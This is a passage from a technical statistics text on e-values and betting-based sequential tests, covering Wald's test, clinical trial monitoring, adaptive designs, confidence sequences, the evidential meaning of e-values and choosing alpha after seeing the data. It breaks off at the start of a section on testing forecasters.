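With a limit of 220 tosses, the betting test has the same power as the fixed-sample test. If the coin is biased, the betting test takes 30 fewer tosses on average. But the researcher must be prepared to make up to 62 more tosses than the fixed sample requires, and will almost always need all of them if the coin is fair.

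Wald's test saves more because it can also stop and accept the null hypothesis. For a type I error of alpha and a type II error of beta, Wald proposed rejecting when the likelihood ratio reaches (1 − beta)/alpha and accepting when it falls to beta/(1 − alpha). With alpha = 0.05 and beta = 0.2, these boundaries are 16 and 0.21. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same or smaller error probabilities has a lower average sample size under either hypothesis. But rejecting at 16 instead of 20 is only acceptable if the researcher stops when the ratio falls to 0.21, because some runs that fall that low would later rise to 16 if they continued.

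Wald's boundaries are also approximate. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that these boundaries guarantee only that the two error probabilities add up to at most alpha + beta. In this example, the type I error could be as high as 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%. Boundaries of 1/alpha = 20 and beta = 0.2 keep both error probabilities within their limits.

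### When the alternative is wrong or unknown

All these figures assume the researcher guessed the bias correctly. If heads has probability 0.55, the fixed-sample test rejects only 34% of the time. The bet on 0.6 rejects about 30% of the time within 220 tosses, and its growth rate is very slightly negative, so it is no longer a power-one test. Spreading the money evenly over heads probabilities from 0.5 to 1 gives a test that is certain to reject eventually for any bias towards heads, but it is slower than a well-chosen single bet. When heads has probability 0.6, the bet on 0.6 reaches 20 after about 150 tosses and the spread bet after about 240.

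Patra and Jha measured this loss of power in their simulated school study, this time with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Their mixture detected the effect in 21% of studies by 200 pupils per group and in 48% by 400. Fixed-sample tests planned for those sizes have power of 52% and 81%. Changing the spread of the mixture did not close the gap. The three versions they tried detected the effect in 17% to 21% of studies by 200 pupils per group.

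E-value tests also need more data than classical tests when the data are examined only once. For normal observations with variance 1, the classical two-sided test rejects when the average is at least 1.96/√n away from zero. Grünwald and colleagues derive an e-value test, tuned to the sample size, whose cut-off is close to 2.72/√n, so rejecting at a given average takes about 1.9 times as many observations. An e-value test that instead uses a standard normal prior on the mean has a cut-off of about 3.3/√n at 100 observations.

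Prior knowledge can recover some of the loss. In *Regularized e-processes*, Martin (2025) raises the score against parameter values that the researcher already considers implausible, so the data can rule them out sooner. The guarantee then holds on average over parameter values, for any prior distribution compatible with what the researcher claims to know, but no longer for every value separately, as the ordinary guarantee does.

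### Planned looks in clinical trials

Clinical trials usually monitor their data with a group sequential design, which sets a boundary for each of a few planned looks. Pocock's version uses the same p-value threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict early on and close to the ordinary threshold at the end, so it loses little power at the final analysis. The related alpha-spending method fixes how much of the error allowance the trial may use by each stage, so the dates of the looks can change as long as the results do not influence them.

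Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, compared such a boundary with an e-process in a simulated trial of up to 200 patients per arm. The response rate was 30% in the control arm and, when there was an effect, 45% in the treatment arm. They analyzed the data after every 10 patients per arm and used a one-sided alpha of 0.025, so the e-process had to reach 40. The e-process bets on pairs of patients, one from each arm. Its wealth grows by 31% when only the treated patient responds, falls by 31% when only the control patient does, and otherwise stays the same. The Bayesian rules stop when the probability that the treatment is better, given the data and a prior, exceeds 0.975 in the uncorrected version or about 0.998 in the calibrated one.

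| Rule | False rejections | Power | Average patients per arm, with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming type boundary | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-process | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Bayesian threshold, calibrated | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |
| Bayesian threshold, uncorrected | 13.5% | 93.2% | 76 |
| Repeated p-values, uncorrected | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |

These results are from 50,000 simulated trials under each hypothesis. The e-process has 14 percentage points less power than the planned boundary and needs almost as many patients on average. Across 18 combinations of response rate, effect size and number of looks, the gap in power ranged from 2 points for large effects to 29 for small ones. Power also depended on the size of the bet. Staking 10% of the wealth on each pair gave 12%, and staking 50% gave 59%.

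Detecting small effects takes especially large samples. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with death rates of 25.7% and 22.9%, modelled on the dexamethasone arm of the RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments. The e-process would need about 3,460 pairs on average, and with 2,000 patients per arm its power was 31%.

Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when the data are tested after every pair of patients. The power of the e-process rises to 75%, while that of the recalibrated boundary falls to 10%. The 10% figure looks like an artefact. The boundary's false rejection rate in that simulation was 4.3%, so the recalibration missed its 2.5% target. If the first two treated patients respond and the first two control patients do not, the estimated variance is zero and the test statistic is infinite, so no boundary can prevent a rejection. This happens in 0.45² × 0.7² = 9.9%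 of trials with an effect and 0.3² × 0.7² = 4.4% of trials without one, almost exactly the reported rates.

Standard theory gives a very different answer. A boundary of this type has the form c/√t, where t is the fraction of planned patients observed so far. For a one-sided alpha of 0.025, c only has to rise from about 2.15 with 20 looks to 2.24 with continuous looks, and power stays near 86%.

Frequent looks alone are therefore no reason to prefer an e-process if the trial has a fixed maximum size and the boundary allows for every look. But the boundary's guarantee holds only if the trial follows the plan. If investigators calibrate an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for five looks and then apply the same formula continuously, the false rejection rate rises from 2.5% to about 4.1%. If they recruit more patients after a disappointing final analysis, the plan has no boundary for the extra data, whereas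 an e-process can continue.

Sokolova and Sokolov suggest running the e-process alongside the planned boundary, with the boundary as the main rule. If either can trigger a rejection, the investigators must split alpha between the two. In this simulation the gain would have been small, because the e-process alone rejected in only 0.2% of trials with an effect.

A sequential test's result can also depend on the order in which patients arrive. Sokolova and Sokolov reanalysed a 1965 trial of four operations for duodenal ulcers, with 100 patients in each group. The original arrival order was not available, so they simulated one. Treatment A had 7 deaths, and treatments B and C had 1 each. The e-process comparing A with B peaked at 15.3, but the one comparing A with C reached 45.8, passing the threshold of 40. Both e-processes finished at about 12.5. Their peaks differed because the single death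 under C came after all seven under A, while the one under B came earlier.

### The link to adaptive designs

Trial statisticians have had their own methods for changing a study midway since around 1990. In a two-stage adaptive design, investigators can use the first-stage results to choose the size of the second stage. They control the type I error rate with a conditional error function A, which sets the level of the second-stage test for each possible first-stage result. The average of A under the null hypothesis must be at most alpha.

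Fisher's product test is an example. At a 5% level, it rejects if the product of the two stages' p-values, P_1 × P_2, is at most 0.0087. If the first-stage p-value is 0.10, the second-stage p-value must be at most 0.087 to reject, so A = 0.087. Statisticians call such rules combination tests.

Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that these designs are formally equivalent to tests that multiply one e-value per stage. Let ψ be 1 if the second stage rejects and 0 otherwise, and define

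E_1 = A/alpha and E_2 = ψ/A.

E_1 is an e-value because A averages at most alpha. E_2 is an e-value given the first stage because the second stage rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most A. In the example, the first stage turns 1 unit into 0.087/0.05 = 1.74. If the second stage rejects, it multiplies this by 1/0.087 = 11.5, which gives 20; otherwise it multiplies it by 0. Conversely, a bettor with wealth M has a conditional error of alpha × M, capped at 1.

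A bettor who is running out of tosses can use this. Suppose the bettor on 0.6 has 8 units and exactly 50 tosses left. The conditional error is 8/20 = 40%, so the bettor may announce an ordinary fixed-sample test of those 50 tosses at the 40% level. If heads has probability 0.6, this test rejects about 84% of the time, compared with 71% for continuing to bet as before. But if the test does not reject, the wealth is 0, and no later study can build on it.

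Adaptive designs usually end with an all-or-nothing bet of this kind, which lets them use all of alpha. An e-value test may instead finish with 12 units, too few to reject but usable as the starting stake for the next study. Brannath and Fischer argue that a test cannot have both advantages in full. They also show how to convert many e-value tests into combination tests that reject whenever the original does and sometimes when it does not. The conversion requires a fixed alpha and more knowledge of how the e-values behave under the null hypothesis, which is not available for some composite nulls.

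### Why 1/alpha is often too strict

As the coin example showed, the false rejection rate is below alpha when the last observation raises the wealth above 1/alpha instead of exactly to it. Statisticians call the excess overshoot. For the bet on 0.6, the rate is about 4.6%, and lowering the threshold from 20 to roughly 18.4 would raise it to 5%. Overshoot is larger when single observations provide more evidence.

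The false rejection rate can also fall below the bound for other reasons. Patra and Jha's e-process had a rate of only 2.2%, against a bound of 5%. They explain that the study ended at 1,000 pupils per group, while the bound covers indefinite monitoring. The wealth could also pass 20 and fall back between looks, and the mixture put weight on effects far from any that occurred.

Fischer and Ramdas make use of the wealth that is otherwise wasted by overshoot. Wealth above 20 doesn't help a test that rejects at 20, so they cap it there and increase what the other outcomes pay. Suppose the bettor on 0.6 has 18 units. A head would give 21.6 and a tail 14.4, which average 18. If the head's payout is capped at 20, the tail can pay 16 and the bet remains fair. The improved test never rejects later than the original and sometimes rejects earlier.

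In simulations with normal data, this saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations when the alternative was known, and 6.3% to 13.9% when the test had to estimate it. For simple problems of this kind, David Siegmund's approximations save even more, but they apply to fewer tests and are exact only as the error rates approach zero. With the cap, the researcher must choose alpha in advance and can never report a score above 20.

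### Estimates at the moment of rejection

A test that stops as soon as it rejects tends to exaggerate the effect. The bet on 0.6 reaches 20 at toss n only if there have been about 7.4 + 0.55n heads. A run that rejects at toss 50 therefore has at least 35 heads, or 70%, while one that rejects at toss 300 has only about 58%. If the true probability is 0.6, early rejections overestimate it because they follow an unusually high share of heads, and the test stops before more tosses can bring that share down. Late rejections underestimate it, but by less. The share of heads at rejection averages about 0.63 across all runs that reject, and about 0.65 among those that reject within 220 tosses.

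Fixed-sample studies have a milder version of this problem if readers see only the significant ones. With 158 tosses, the share of heads averages 0.61 in the studies that reject. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials which estimated that, for trials with a p-value between 0.001 and 0.05, the 95% interval contains the true effect only about 90% of the time.

### Confidence sequences

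An e-process can also give a range of plausible values. The researcher runs a separate e-process against every possible heads probability θ and keeps the values whose e-process has never reached 1/alpha:

C_t = {θ : E_s(θ) < 1/alpha for every s up to t}.

The sets C_t form a confidence sequence. A set can exclude the true value only if the e-process against that value reaches 1/alpha at some point, and by Ville's inequality this happens with probability at most alpha. With alpha = 0.05, the probability that every C_t contains the true value is therefore at least 95%, however the researcher decides when to stop.

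For the coin, the e-process for each θ can use the same even spread of money over heads probabilities from 0 to 1, with the odds implied by that θ. The table shows the values of θ whose e-process is below 20 at the time of the look. Earlier looks may have already excluded some of these values.

| Data | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval from the e-processes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 heads in 100 tosses | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.75 |
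| 600 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.65 |

The anytime-valid interval is 1.6 times as wide as the ordinary one after 100 tosses and 1.8 times as wide after 1,000. At 100 tosses, the ordinary interval has a lower end of 0.504, so it just excludes a fair coin, while the wider interval includes 0.5. With repeated looks at the data, only the wider interval keeps its 95% guarantee.

A confidence sequence does not correct the point estimate. If a run stops with 70% heads, 0.70 is still likely to be too high, although the interval around it shows the uncertainty. Stopping at the first rejection also leaves the effect size uncertain. With 60% heads, the spread bet rejects a fair coin after about 280 tosses, when the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.69. The lower end is always close to 0.5 then, because the test stops as soon as it can exclude 0.5. A researcher who wants to know how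 biased the coin is has to keep tossing, which the guarantee allows.

The 95% guarantee also applies to all experiments, not to those selected for their results. If the coin is fair, every experiment that rejects fairness has an interval that misses the true value. A journal that published only rejections would therefore publish only wrong intervals for fair coins, even though in at least 95% of all the experiments the interval contained the true value at every point.

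## What a large or small e-value says about the hypothesis

Researchers can reject the null hypothesis when an e-value reaches 20, but many would rather read the value itself as a measure of evidence. They then need to know what the evidence is against, whether it favours another hypothesis, and how likely the null hypothesis still is.

### Why a gain at fair odds counts as evidence

If a hypothesis is true, someone betting at the odds it implies has at most a 1/20 chance of multiplying their money by 20. A bettor who manages it was therefore either lucky or right to doubt the hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues contrast this betting score with the p-value. A betting score casts doubt on a hypothesis when a statistic is large relative to its expected value, whereas a p-value does so when a statistic is extreme.

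Ramdas and Wang suggest describing e-values with Harold Jeffreys's rule of thumb for likelihood ratios, which treats values above about 3 as substantial evidence, above 10 as strong, above 32 as very strong and above 100 as decisive. These labels are only conventions, and they do not suit every bet. For example, an all-or-nothing bet that returns 10 when the p-value is at most 0.1, and 0 otherwise, can give an e-value of 10 for a result that most researchers would consider weak.

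### Why an e-value of 20 does not make the null 5% probable

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of such a gain is at most 1/20. The probability that the null hypothesis is true, given the gain, also depends on how plausible that hypothesis was beforehand and how often false null hypotheses produce such gains.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 null hypotheses, 900 of them true, with an alpha of 0.05 and power of 80%. On average, they reject 80 of the 100 false ones and up to 45 of the 900 true ones. So up to 36% of their rejections (45 of 125) are wrong, even though each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

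Suppose each test has an e-value of 20 if it rejects the null hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Each of these 125 rejections then has an e-value of 20, but it multiplies the odds against the null hypothesis by only 0.80/0.05 = 16, which is the test's power divided by its type I error rate. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (2016) calls this the rejection ratio. It would equal 20 only if the test detected every real effect.

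If the e-value is the likelihood ratio of the true alternative to a simple null hypothesis, a value of 20 multiplies the odds of the alternative against the null by 20. The final odds still depend on the starting odds.

| Share of null hypotheses that are true | Probability of the null hypothesis after a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

The best threshold for a decision depends on the same odds and on the loss from each kind of mistake. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* derives the threshold for a Bayes factor as the prior odds of the null hypothesis times the loss from a false rejection, divided by the loss from a missed effect. If 90% of null hypotheses are true and the two losses are equal, the threshold is 9. If the loss from a false rejection is ten times as large, the threshold is 90. Ville's inequality limits the false rejection rate at either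 threshold but doesn't determine which is better.

### Why a large e-value need not favour the distribution bet on

After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the bettor who assumed a heads probability of 0.6 has about 25,000 units. This is overwhelming evidence against a fair coin, but it does not show that the heads probability is 0.6. These tosses are about 9,400 times as probable if the heads probability is 0.8 as if it is 0.6. The bettor profits because 0.6, though also wrong, is closer to the truth than 0.5.

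Data compression gives a more extreme example. Suppose the zip program shortens a string of 10,000 supposedly random bits by 10 bits, which gives an e-value of 1,024 against fair coin flips. The distribution implied by zip gives this string a probability of 2^(−9,990). Suppose the bits actually came from a random number generator that expands a random 32-bit seed into a long string. If each seed gives a different string, the generator gives this string a probability of 2^(−32), which is 2^9,958 times the probability under zip's distribution. Zip's distribution is therefore a very poor description of the source, but it fits this string slightly better than fair coin flips do, which is enough to produce a large e-value.

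Chugg and colleagues therefore distinguish alternatives that someone might believe from those that only help to detect a false null hypothesis. The bet on a bounded mean implies a different alternative for each distribution in the null hypothesis. To find out whether an alternative is any good, a researcher has to test it as a null hypothesis.

### When a small e-value favours the null

A small e-value can result from a poor bet. A constant e-value of 1 never rises, however false the null hypothesis is, and a bettor who stakes too much on the right side can still go broke. Ramdas and Wang give an example with one normal observation of variance 1, where the null hypothesis puts the mean at 0 and the bettor backs a mean of 5. An observation of 2 has a one-sided p-value of 0.023, which is evidence against the null hypothesis, but the e-value is only e^(5×2 − 25/2) = 0.08 because the observation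 fits a mean of 0 better than a mean of 5. It fits a mean of 2 better than either, and a bet on 2 would have given an e-value of e² = 7.4.

An e-value below 1 can favour the null hypothesis over a particular rival. Chugg and colleagues require that its reciprocal be an e-value when the rival is treated as the null, and that the rival be a serious hypothesis about the world. A likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses always meets the first requirement. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood ratio for a heads probability of 0.6 against a fair coin is 0.13, and its reciprocal is 7.7. This is fairly good evidence for a fair coin over a heads probability of 0.6. The same tosses favour a fair coin over 0.55 by a factor of only 1.7, and hardly at all over 0.51.

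With a composite null hypothesis, the reciprocal often fails the first requirement. In the earlier example with two tosses, the second toss differs from the first with probability 0.8 under the alternative, and the null hypothesis contains every coin. Universal inference gives 1.6 if the outcome changes and 0.1 if it repeats. Under the alternative, the reciprocal averages 0.8/1.6 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.5, so it is not an e-value. The score of 0.1 is so low partly because the null hypothesis includes a coin that always repeats, so it supports the null hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. The numeraire, the e-value with the highest expected logarithm under the alternative, gives 1.6 or 0.4. Its reciprocal averages 0.8/1.6 + 0.2/0.4 = 1, so a low value of the numeraire is valid evidence against the alternative. This holds in general because the numeraire E* satisfies E_Q[E/E*] ≤ 1 under the alternative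 Q for every e-value E, including the constant 1.

### What error statisticians and likelihoodists want from evidence

Chugg and colleagues sort views of statistical evidence into three traditions, which disagree about whether such numbers measure evidence at all.

Error statisticians want a bound on the probability of being misled. Their best argument is that without one, a determined researcher can produce "strong evidence" for anything by trying enough analyses or sampling for long enough. They therefore hold that a result supports a claim only if the method would rarely have produced it if the claim were false. On this view, the number of looks at the data and any unreported analyses are part of the evidence. An e-process provides the bound they want under optional stopping. But as the base-rate example shows, an error rate describes what happens over many experiments with true null hypotheses,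 while a scientist usually wants to know whether a particular null hypothesis is true.

Likelihoodists hold that data can be evidence for or against a hypothesis only relative to another hypothesis. If a coin is fair, any particular sequence of 100 tosses has probability 2^(−100), so a small probability alone cannot count against fairness. The evidence against fairness depends on whether some rival hypothesis makes the data more probable, and by what factor.

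These ratios also do not depend on the stopping rule. A rule that calls for stopping after certain data does so whichever hypothesis is true, so it multiplies the probability of those data by the same factor under both, and the factor cancels in the ratio. As *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains, a rule such as "stop when p falls below 0.05" makes some data especially likely under both hypotheses. The same work stresses that an error rate must take the stopping rule into account, because it measures how often the whole procedure goes wrong.

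For a likelihood ratio between two fixed hypotheses, the positions are compatible. The ratio does not depend on the stopping rule, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is at most 5%. The positions can conflict when the alternative is composite. One common solution, the generalized likelihood ratio, divides the likelihood of the best-fitting alternative by that of the best-fitting member of the null hypothesis. For a fair coin, this ratio is certain to exceed 20 eventually, by the law of the iterated logarithm. Someone who uses it and ignores the stopping rule can therefore always find "evidence" against a fair coin. The method of mixtures avoids this by fixing the weights of the alternatives in advance.

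### The Bayesian argument about stopping

Bayesians express belief as probability. They start with a prior distribution and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. If the prior accurately represents what someone believed before seeing the data, the posterior represents what that person should believe now. The reason for stopping doesn't change the posterior, because the person has already taken into account all the data that led to the decision to stop.

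The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended this position in 2014 with a simulation, which de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, repeat and extend. The observations are normal with variance 1, the null hypothesis puts their mean at 0, and the alternative gives the mean a standard normal prior. With even prior odds, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor

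B_n = exp(n²x̄²/(2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1),

where x̄ is the average of the n observations. Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments with a mean of 0 and 20,000 with a mean drawn from the prior. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. In fact only odds for an effect could stop a run early, because the odds for the null hypothesis cannot exceed √26 = 5.1 to 1 by then.

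Among the experiments that ended with odds of about 5 to 1 for an effect, about five times as many came from the alternative as from the null hypothesis, and the same held for other odds. Posterior odds can therefore be interpreted the same way with or without optional stopping. This is because every data sequence with a Bayes factor of 5 is five times as probable under the alternative, averaged over the prior, as under the null hypothesis. Adding up the probabilities of any number of such sequences leaves the ratio at 5. The stopping rule determines which sequences are in the sum, but it does not change the ratio for any of them.

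De Heide and Grünwald accept the mathematics but point out that it averages over the prior. Researchers use a standard normal prior by default because it is convenient, but few believe that true effects follow that distribution. If half of the null hypotheses are true, and all real effects are 0.2 in size, half of them positive and half negative, the formula above gives the wrong odds.

| Data | Odds with the default prior | Actual odds |
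|---|---|---|
| 5 observations, average 1.24 | 10 to 1 for an effect | 1.7 to 1 for an effect |
| 25 observations, average 0.57 | 10 to 1 for an effect | 5.3 to 1 for an effect |
| 25 observations, average 0 | 5.1 to 1 for no effect | 1.6 to 1 for no effect |

In the first two rows, stated odds of 10 to 1 exaggerate the evidence more after 5 observations than after 25, so it matters here when researchers stop. Those who stop as soon as they see 10 to 1 will collect more of the early results, in which the exaggeration is greatest.

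How serious the problem is depends on the kind of prior. Some default priors depend on the sample size or other features of the design, so deciding to collect more data changes the prior and leaves Rouder's check undefined. For a fixed default prior the check succeeds, but it describes an imaginary population of effects. De Heide and Grünwald found that a stricter form of calibration holds under optional stopping only for special priors on certain nuisance parameters, such as the weight 1/σ on the unknown standard deviation in the t-test. They agree with Rouder about purely subjective priors, but add that nearly all statisticians who use Bayesian methods in practice are pragmatic about their priors.

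The error bound in Rouder's example holds despite the reply. The null hypothesis is simple, so the Bayes factor is a test martingale. Under the null hypothesis, it reaches 10 with probability at most 10%, however unrealistic the prior is. Patra and Jha accordingly list false-alarm control and coherence given a prior as separate guarantees. A researcher who reports a Bayes factor should say which guarantee they are relying on.

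### Which Bayes factors are e-values

A Bayes factor is always an e-value when the null hypothesis is simple, but usually not when the null is composite. With a composite null, the Bayes factor is a fair bet only on average over the prior on the null. Ramdas and Wang describe such a result as internally consistent for the scientist who holds the prior, but unconvincing to others.

Grünwald and colleagues show that a suitable pair of priors can restore the guarantee. The researcher chooses any prior on the alternative, which determines a matching prior on the null hypothesis. When the closest mixture of null distributions exists, the Bayes factor with these two priors is an e-value and is also the numeraire.

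The matching prior can look odd as a statement of belief. In the earlier example of two tosses, tails then heads, spreading belief evenly over all heads probabilities gave a Bayes factor of 6, which was not an e-value. The matching prior puts all its probability on a fair coin and gives 4. Nobody who is unsure about the coin would hold that belief beforehand. The prior's only merit is that it makes the bet fair or unfavourable for every coin in the null hypothesis. Grünwald and colleagues concede that the construction may feel "un-Bayesian", but consider this a small drawback given that the resulting Bayes factor also controls the type I error.

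### A comparison on 21 criteria

Chugg and colleagues collect 21 criteria for a measure of evidence, mostly from the three traditions, and mark how well each measure meets them. The table shows some criteria on which the measures differ. The last column covers e-values and e-processes together, and "some" means that only some of them meet the criterion.

| Criterion | p-value | Likelihood ratio, two simple hypotheses | Bayes factor, subjective prior | E-value or e-process |
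|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can judge one hypothesis without a rival | yes | no | no | yes |
| Limits long-run errors | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Means the same at any sample size | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Favours the true hypothesis as data accumulate | no | yes | yes | some |
| Combines studies that depend on each other in unknown ways | yes | no | no | yes |
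| Does not depend on why the experiment stopped | no | yes | yes | some |
| Criteria fully met, out of 21 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 12 |

The Bayes factor from Rouder's example, which is also an e-value, illustrates the criterion about sample size. An average 2.05 standard errors from zero has a two-sided p-value of 0.04 at any sample size, but the e-value is 2.0 with 10 observations and 0.08 with 10,000. In the larger sample the average is only 0.02, which is much closer to the null value of zero than to most of the means that are plausible under the prior. The result depends on the prior, but it shows how the same p-value can accompany evidence for or against the null hypothesis.

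Chugg and colleagues conclude that e-values meet the most criteria among measures that can handle composite hypotheses, but their own marks do not plainly support this. Subjective Bayes factors fully meet 14 criteria, compared with 12 that all e-values and e-processes meet. The conclusion holds only if one discounts the Bayes factor's six marks for combining studies and stopping early, which carry the caveat that Bayes factors generally give no valid error rates. A likelihoodist or Bayesian would see no reason to discount those marks.

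The totals deserve little weight in any case. Chugg and colleagues themselves warn that the list is not a scorecard, and several criteria overlap. Ramdas and Grünwald also helped develop the method they are assessing, and some of the criteria come from the literature that promotes it, such as the requirement that evidence can still be combined when one study's result decides whether the next takes place. That requirement is reasonable, but researchers outside that literature might have chosen different criteria. The individual marks are more useful than the totals because readers can check each one and decide how much it matters to them.

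### Many e-values for the same data

One objection is that the e-value depends on the choice of bet as well as on the data and the null hypothesis. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, a bet on a heads probability of 0.6 gives an e-value of 7.5, a bet spread evenly over all heads probabilities gives 0.91, and a bet on 0.8 gives 0.0002. All three are valid e-values against a fair coin.

Chugg and colleagues reply that other measures have the same problem, since one can often define several p-values for a hypothesis, and Bayes factors depend on the prior. They concede that p-values have an advantage in simple problems, where statisticians agree that the best test is the most powerful one. There is less agreement that the expected logarithm is the right standard for e-values, and it can be extended to composite alternatives in several ways.

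The reply shows that e-values are no worse than Bayes factors in this respect, but the difficulty remains. For the coin, nearly everyone would compute the same one-sided p-value of 0.028, while the three e-values differ by a factor of more than 30,000. An e-value therefore needs to come with a description of the bet and a reason to believe the researcher chose the bet before seeing the data. An e-value of 0.0002 from a bet on 0.8 is informative about 0.8, but a reader who didn't know what the bet was might take it for overwhelming support for a fair coin.

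### Incoherence between nested hypotheses

Another objection applies when one hypothesis contains another. If the data refute "the bag is of type A or type B", they should refute "the bag is of type A" at least as strongly. Statisticians call a measure of evidence coherent if the evidence against a hypothesis never exceeds the evidence against a smaller one inside it. David Bickel observed in 2024 that the numeraire can violate this condition.

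Suppose type A bags hold half red and half white marbles, and type B bags hold half blue and half white. Under the alternative hypothesis, the bag holds half red and half blue marbles. Someone draws one marble.

| Marble | Numeraire against "A or B" | Likelihood ratio against A alone | Universal inference against "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 2 | infinite | 1 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 0 |

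A red marble gives a score of 2 against "A or B" but only 1 against A, although A is the only type of bag in the null hypothesis that could have produced it. Universal inference is always coherent, but here its score never exceeds 1, so it cannot provide evidence against "A or B" from one draw. Ramdas and Wang describe this as a trade-off between growth and ease of interpretation.

The incoherence is less damaging than it looks, because any e-value against "A or B" is also an e-value against A. Its expected value is at most 1 for every distribution in the larger hypothesis, which includes every distribution in A. A researcher who chose the numeraire for "A or B" in advance may therefore also report its value of 2 against A. The conflict arises because the table compares two different bets, each designed for its own null hypothesis. A bet against A alone can put all its money on blue marbles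 being possible, whereas a bet against "A or B" has to do well on both colours. The researcher still cannot look at both scores and report the higher one. Someone who needs consistent statements about many nested hypotheses should use one score for all of them or accept the lower scores of universal inference.

### The likelihood principle

Likelihoodists have a more fundamental complaint, based on the likelihood principle. Under this principle, two results are equal evidence about a parameter if their likelihoods are proportional as functions of that parameter. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived it from two other principles that many statisticians accept. One is that a summary which retains all the information about the parameter also retains all the evidence. The other is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that was run matters. Statisticians still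 dispute the derivation because its conclusion rules out standard p-values.

Some e-values also violate the likelihood principle. Suppose one researcher plans 100 tosses, another plans to stop at the 60th head, and both end with 60 heads in 100 tosses. Their likelihoods are proportional, but only the first researcher can use the all-or-nothing bet on at least 59 heads in 100 tosses, which pays 22.6 units. The second can't use it because that experiment always ends with 60 heads. Likelihood ratios against a fixed alternative, and universal inference with a fixed mixture, give both researchers the same e-value.

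Chugg and colleagues point out that every e-value satisfies a weaker version of the likelihood principle, because for each distribution in the null hypothesis it is at most a likelihood ratio against that distribution. This will not satisfy a strict likelihoodist, who wants the likelihoods to determine the evidence completely. In many problems, though, a researcher can respect both the strict principle and the error bound by choosing only e-processes that depend on the data through the likelihoods. When the null hypothesis is composite, it is still unknown whether e-processes can handle every counterfactual change to an experiment, such as giving a meter an upper limit that no reading reached.

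### Choosing alpha after seeing the data

The error guarantee of a test covers only a significance level fixed in advance. A researcher who planned a test at the 5% level and finds a p-value of 0.001 therefore cannot use the guarantee to claim a rejection at the 0.1% level. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) shows that e-values allow a claim close to this one.

The guarantee concerns expected loss, which statisticians call risk. Suppose that a false rejection at level a costs 1/a, so it costs 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. The researcher may choose a in any way after seeing the data, but rejects only if the e-value E is at least 1/a. The loss is then 1/a when the test rejects and 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds E. Under the null hypothesis, therefore,

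expected loss ≤ E_P[E] ≤ 1.

If a is fixed in advance, this inequality reduces to the usual statement that the probability of a false rejection is at most a.

P-values do not have this property. Grünwald imagines a health authority that can respond to a vaccine trial by vaccinating people over 60, everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine does not work well enough, these actions cost 20, 100 and 500 units, and the authority wants an expected loss of at most 1. It takes the most drastic action for which the p-value times the cost is at most 1, which means thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is uniform, the expected loss is

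(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6.

In another of Grünwald's examples, the authority sees only one possible action, but its advisers propose more drastic actions when the p-value is lower. The expected loss is then 3, and it can grow without limit as more levels of action are added. Scientists who mark results with one, two or three asterisks according to the p-value make the same mistake.

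The guarantee also covers decisions that nobody foresaw. Grünwald describes a company that reads two 15-year-old studies of a medication, both of which tested at the 5% level and found p-values below 0.01. Production was too expensive then but is now cheaper, and the company would produce the medication if the studies had rejected at the 1% level. With an e-value above 100, it could do so and keep the bound on its expected loss, whereas p-values below 0.01 provide no such bound.

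When a researcher chooses the significance level after seeing the data, a bound on expected loss does not limit the error rate among experiments that announce a particular level. Suppose a bet pays 100 with probability 0.01 if the null hypothesis is true, and nothing otherwise. The researcher announces a level of 1% when the bet pays and 5% when it does not. When the null hypothesis is true, every experiment with an announced level of 1% ends in a false rejection, although the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is within the bound. If the researcher never announces a level above 5%, the overall rate of false rejections stays at or below 5%, because every rejection requires an e-value of at least 20.

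The bound also depends on the e-value at the time of stopping, not on its peak. If the e-value peaks at 400 but is 30 when the experiment stops, a researcher who chooses the level afterwards may claim rejection at level 1/30 but not 1/400. A rejection remains valid after the e-value falls only if its level was fixed in advance.

Grünwald proves that, under mild conditions, any decision rule that has this kind of guarantee and cannot be improved on must use an e-value. The choice of bet still matters, because an all-or-nothing bet at the 5% level gives an e-value of at most 20. It could not justify an action that requires an e-value of 100, even if the p-value were one in a million. A researcher who expects others to use the result for higher-stakes decisions should choose a bet whose e-value keeps rising as the data become more extreme.

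## Testing a forecaster's probabilities as outcomes arrive

A weather service or a bookmaker states a new probability for each event, often without a model that sets probabilities for the whole sequence in advance. A bettor can still test these forecasts, because each bet requires only the probability stated for the next event.

### The game between Forecaster and Skeptic

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer) describes the test as a game. Forecaster states probabilities, and Skeptic tests them by betting at the odds they imply. Skeptic starts with wealth K_0 = 1, and each round n has four steps.

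1. Forecaster states a probability p_n for an event, such as rain tomorrow.
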